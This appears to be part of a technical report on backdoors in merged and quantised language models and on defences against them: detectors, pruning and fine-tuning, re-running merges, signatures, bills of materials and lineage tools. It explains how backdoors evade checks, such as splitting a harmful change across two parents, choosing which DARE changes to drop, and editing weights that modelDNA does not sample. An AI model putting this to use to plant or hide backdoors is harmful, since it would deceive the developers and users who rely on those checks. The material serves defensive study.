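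ConfGuard, another detector, looks for runs of words that the model generates with unusually high confidence. Chen and colleagues measured its F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most triggered inputs and raises few false alarms. ConfGuard scored 0% on SMOKE's altered parents and 78% to 87% on the merged models. It also scored 83% to 88% on the adapted Merge Hijacking parents that BEAT missed. These tests also used known triggers.

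### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the model on clean examples. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) lists it as a defence for classifiers but not for text-generating models. The paper warns that pruning can lower accuracy and that fine-tuning fails against attackers who prepare for it. Its own defence merges the suspect model with a clean one and adds harmless background text to prompts. The paper reports that this lowers attack success rates by up to 98%.

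SMOKE tested pruning and fine-tuning separately. It also tested CROW, which trains a model to keep its internal representations consistent from layer to layer. The table shows how often the merged Qwen models complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. With no defence, they complied 95% to 96% of the time.

| Defence | Applied to the parent | Applied after task arithmetic | Applied after TIES | Applied after DARE |
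|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0% | 25.0% | 81.7% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 94–95% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| CROW | 0% | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |

Pruning and CROW worked well on the parent, but both mostly failed on models merged with TIES. Fine-tuning the parent on 200 safety examples activated the backdoor before the merge, and the parent then complied with 95.8% of triggered requests. It still refused every request without the trigger, so a developer could have believed the extra safety training had worked.

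These results cover one altered parent and one merge partner. They also don't show how much the treatments reduced the models' normal abilities, so they are weak support for applying any of these defences routinely.

### Could a hub test every merge?

A large hub could probably run a basic safety test on every known merge. Running the 520 AdvBench prompts on the 14,455 merged models that Wei and colleagues counted would produce about 7.5 million answers. Assuming one graphics processor produces an answer per second, this would take about 87 days, or three days with 30 processors. The estimate leaves out the time to download the models and judge their answers.

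Quantised models would need their own tests, because quantisation can activate harmful behaviour. Testing the 124,908 quantised models that Wei and colleagues counted would take one processor about two years at the same speed. The hub would also miss any merge the uploader hadn't declared, unless it tested every model.

This testing would find models like TrojanMerge's, but more computing power wouldn't solve the problem of unknown triggers. A hub also couldn't test every possible merge in advance, because each pair of parent models can produce many merges, depending on the method and coefficients.

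## Can a merge or a conversion be checked against its inputs?

A merge or conversion can usually be checked if the checker has the inputs and knows exactly what the program did with them. Few people could afford to repeat the training of a large model, but merging and conversion take much less computation, so the checker can run them again and compare the results.

### Comparing a converted file with the original

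Converting a model to another format at the same precision should not change any of its weights. The checker matches the tensors (tables of weights) in the two files by name, then compares their shapes and values. HiddenLayer noted that only a program can do this. The test is much stronger than the conversion bot's size check, which ignored the values.

Some differences between a converted model and its original are harmless. In *modelDNA*, which describes their tool for tracing a model's ancestry, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report that the GGUF converter reorders some rows in Llama-type models. A checker has to reverse that reordering before comparing the files. If the conversion also lowered the precision from 32 bits to 16, the checker should round the original's weights in the same way. The two files should then match exactly.

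The checker must read the original without running its code. Code in a malicious pickle file could harm the checker's computer, and it could also alter the weights as they load, so that the checker would compare the converted file with altered weights. PyTorch's current format makes this possible because it stores the raw numbers separately from the pickle instructions that describe them. A program can parse those instructions for each tensor's name, shape and position without executing them.

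People have used weight comparisons to settle disputes. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough in September 2024, but members of the public compared its weights with other models' weights and found that the claims did not hold up.

### Repeating a merge

Repeating a merge takes more information than repeating a conversion:

- **The exact parents.** An owner can replace the weights in a repository without changing its name. The recipe should therefore pin each parent to one version, using the identifier that the hub gives every recorded change.
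- **The full recipe.** This includes the method and every coefficient. If software chose the coefficients automatically, the publisher should give the final values.
- **The tool's version.** A correction to the merging program can change its output.
- **The numerical precision.** Calculating in 16 bits gives slightly different results from calculating in 32 bits and rounding at the end.
- **The random seed.** This is the starting number that determines which weight changes DARE drops.

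If two parent models have values of 0.2 and 0.6 for the same weight, and the recipe is a simple average, the merged weight should be 0.4. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so rounding can move the result by only about 0.001. If the published model has 0.43, the difference is about 30 times what rounding could cause.

One wrong weight doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. A merge with shares of 42.5% and 57.5% would also give 0.43, so the publisher may have misreported the recipe. If the same unequal shares fit all the other weights, the stated recipe is probably wrong. If the simple average fits every layer except one, somebody probably edited that layer after the merge. Mithril's researchers made PoisonGPT with this kind of single-layer edit.

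Checkers should aim for an exact match where they can. A checker who accepts any difference below 0.001 in a weight lets an attacker change billions of weights by up to that amount, and many small changes can together alter the model's behavior.

If the random seed for a merge isn't published, an attacker has more ways to alter the merge without being detected. When DARE drops half the changes from each of two parents, each merged weight can take any of four values, and a checker without the seed can confirm only that each weight has one of them. A dishonest publisher could therefore choose which changes to drop instead of drawing them at random. No known attack does this, and publishing the seed would make it much harder. Even with the seed, the checker may need the same software and type of processor, because the same seed can produce different random numbers on a GPU and a CPU.

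An exact match shows that the publisher followed the recipe, but not that the parents were harmless. A merge of parents with a dormant backdoor passes this check, because merging them as the recipe specifies activates the backdoor.

Being able to repeat the merge still helps after someone finds a problem. An investigator can run it again without one of the parents and test the result, then do the same for each of the others. TrojanMerge splits a harmful change between two parents, so removing either one should make the harm mostly disappear, which would suggest that both were involved.

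### Repeating a quantisation

The simplest quantisation methods round each weight by a fixed rule, so a checker with the original model and the right software can reproduce the file exactly. Other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and adjust the quantisation to keep its behaviour on that text close to the original's. A different sample gives a different file, so a checker can reproduce the file only if the publisher also shares the text and the settings used to process it.

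Without the calibration data, a checker can only measure how similar the converted model is to the original. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of weights from a four-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B with the original and found a cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. This identifies the parent convincingly, but they warn that at four bits or fewer, rounding looks much like light fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning may be enough to add a backdoor, so a high similarity score does not show that the converter only rounded the weights.

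Even exact repetition would approve the quantised models of Egashira and colleagues, which turn harmful when the software rounds the weights correctly.

### Hashes, signatures and build attestations

A checker also needs to know that their copies of the files are the ones the publisher used. They can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from the files. The usual kind is SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but not who made them. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash beside it too.

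A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim describes the model, for example by giving its benchmark score. In each case the signature proves who made the claim, but whether to believe the claim depends on whether the signer can be trusted.

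A build attestation is a provenance claim about a particular job, ideally signed by the system that ran it. SLSA, a framework for ordinary software, specifies what to record. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, a SLSA record includes the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters and the hashes of everything the build depended on. For a merge, the dependencies would be the parents and the merging tool, and the parameters would include the coefficients and the seed. Such a record would give a checker nearly everything needed to repeat the merge.

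None of these records would have helped much against a hijacked conversion service that held its own signing key, because the attacker's code could have put a valid signature on an altered model. Google (2025) similarly says its promise about signed models holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Someone who independently repeated the conversion would still find the altered weights.

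### How widely publishers use them

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature covers the tokenizer and settings as well as the weights, so a chat template changed after signing would also fail verification.

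Publishers can sign models with their own keys or through the Sigstore service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate tied to a developer's or program's login, which lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so a company can watch for models that someone has signed in its name without permission.

OMS does not yet provide much of what a checker needs to repeat a merge. CoSAI described signed provenance attestations as a feature for future releases. The package listing for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the version available in May 2026, also lists the signing of model card information as planned.

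Adoption of model signing is easiest to see on hubs run by large companies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS also works with Google's Kaggle. Neither source gives a number for signed models on Hugging Face, where most merging takes place.

When researchers last counted, few people on Hugging Face signed their commits, the recorded changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. In software more generally, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because one is a share of repositories and the other a share of commits. Hugging Face may also have caught up somewhat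 since 2023.

Checking those signatures independently was also difficult. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display to tell whether a signature was valid.

Bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what a product contains, are at an even earlier stage. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. SPDX added its fields in version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and confusion caused by two competing standards.

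In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used public information to generate a bill of materials in CycloneDX format for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The files scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39% named any training data, and only 211 had a meaningful description of the model.

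The generator may have caused some of the gaps, because several fields, including intended use, were empty in every file even though many model cards discuss intended use. Filling in a field raises the score whether or not the information is true. The fields in the study don't appear to include a model's parents, so a merged model could score well even if no one can tell which models went into it.

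### Working out the parents from the weights

Nobody can repeat a merge without knowing its parent models, and most uploaders on Hugging Face don't declare any. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models from January 2025. More than half had no entry for the licence or for the reuse method (fine-tuning, merging or quantisation).

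Ajibode and colleagues trained a program that uses configuration files and tags to predict the missing entries. This raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788 and showed that many seemingly isolated merges were part of longer chains. Fully checking a model from one of these chains would require repeating every step. The predictions can help fill in neglected records, but they are weak evidence against a dishonest uploader, who can edit both the configuration file and the tags.

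Weights are harder to disguise, and *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that uses only weights to check whether two models share ancestry. On small benchmarks, it separated related from unrelated models perfectly (AUROC 1.0). The related models included some that the paper calls LoRA-merged, but these are models with an adapter added to their own base, not combinations of several parents. The test can't tell which of two related models came first.

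Other methods need only a model's outputs, so they work on models whose weights are private. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests one such method on 160 true pairs of base and derived models and 2,400 false ones. The method had a recall of 91.25% and a precision of 99.32%, so it found 146 of the true pairs and raised one false alarm. None of the derived models were merges here either. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) rebuilds a whole family tree from outputs, but each model in the tree can have only one parent, so a merged model doesn't fit.

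Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA is the only one of these tools that estimates a merge's recipe. It reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model's 15 gigabytes, sampling the same positions in every model. The user supplies a list of possible parents, and the tool searches for the shares, adding up to 100%, that best reproduce the merged weights, much as shares of 42.5% and 57.5% explained the value of 0.43.

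Models fine-tuned from the same base are hard to tell apart by their raw weights, so the tool uses their task vectors, which differ much more.

Bin Adil and Aamir compared the tool's estimates with published recipes:

| Merged model | Published recipe | What the tool recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Two parents, with shares that vary by layer | Shares that correlated with the published ones at 0.999 in attention layers and 0.970 in the other main layers |
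| Monarch-7B (DARE with TIES) | 36%, 34% and 30% | 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% |

These results are impressive, but they cover only two merges, and the tool's own developers ran the tests. For Monarch-7B, the tool recovered the shares but did not identify the model as a merge, because DARE's random dropping had left too much unexplained variation.

The tool's result depends heavily on the list of possible parents. In a third test, on a descendant of Monarch-7B, the tool correctly gave Monarch a share of 100% when it was on the list. When the list contained earlier ancestors but not Monarch, the tool gave one of them a share of 44%, which would be wrong to read as part of a merge recipe. The tool's automatic scan doesn't solve this problem, because it flags a merge only when the parents come from different model families, and most merges combine versions of the same base.

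Bin Adil and Aamir did not test the tool on tampered merges. It would probably miss a careful attacker, because the sampling positions are public. The tool reads about 3% of the weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 table. An attacker could leave those weights alone and change the rest, and the estimated recipe would still match the declared one. Repeating the whole merge would reveal the changes.
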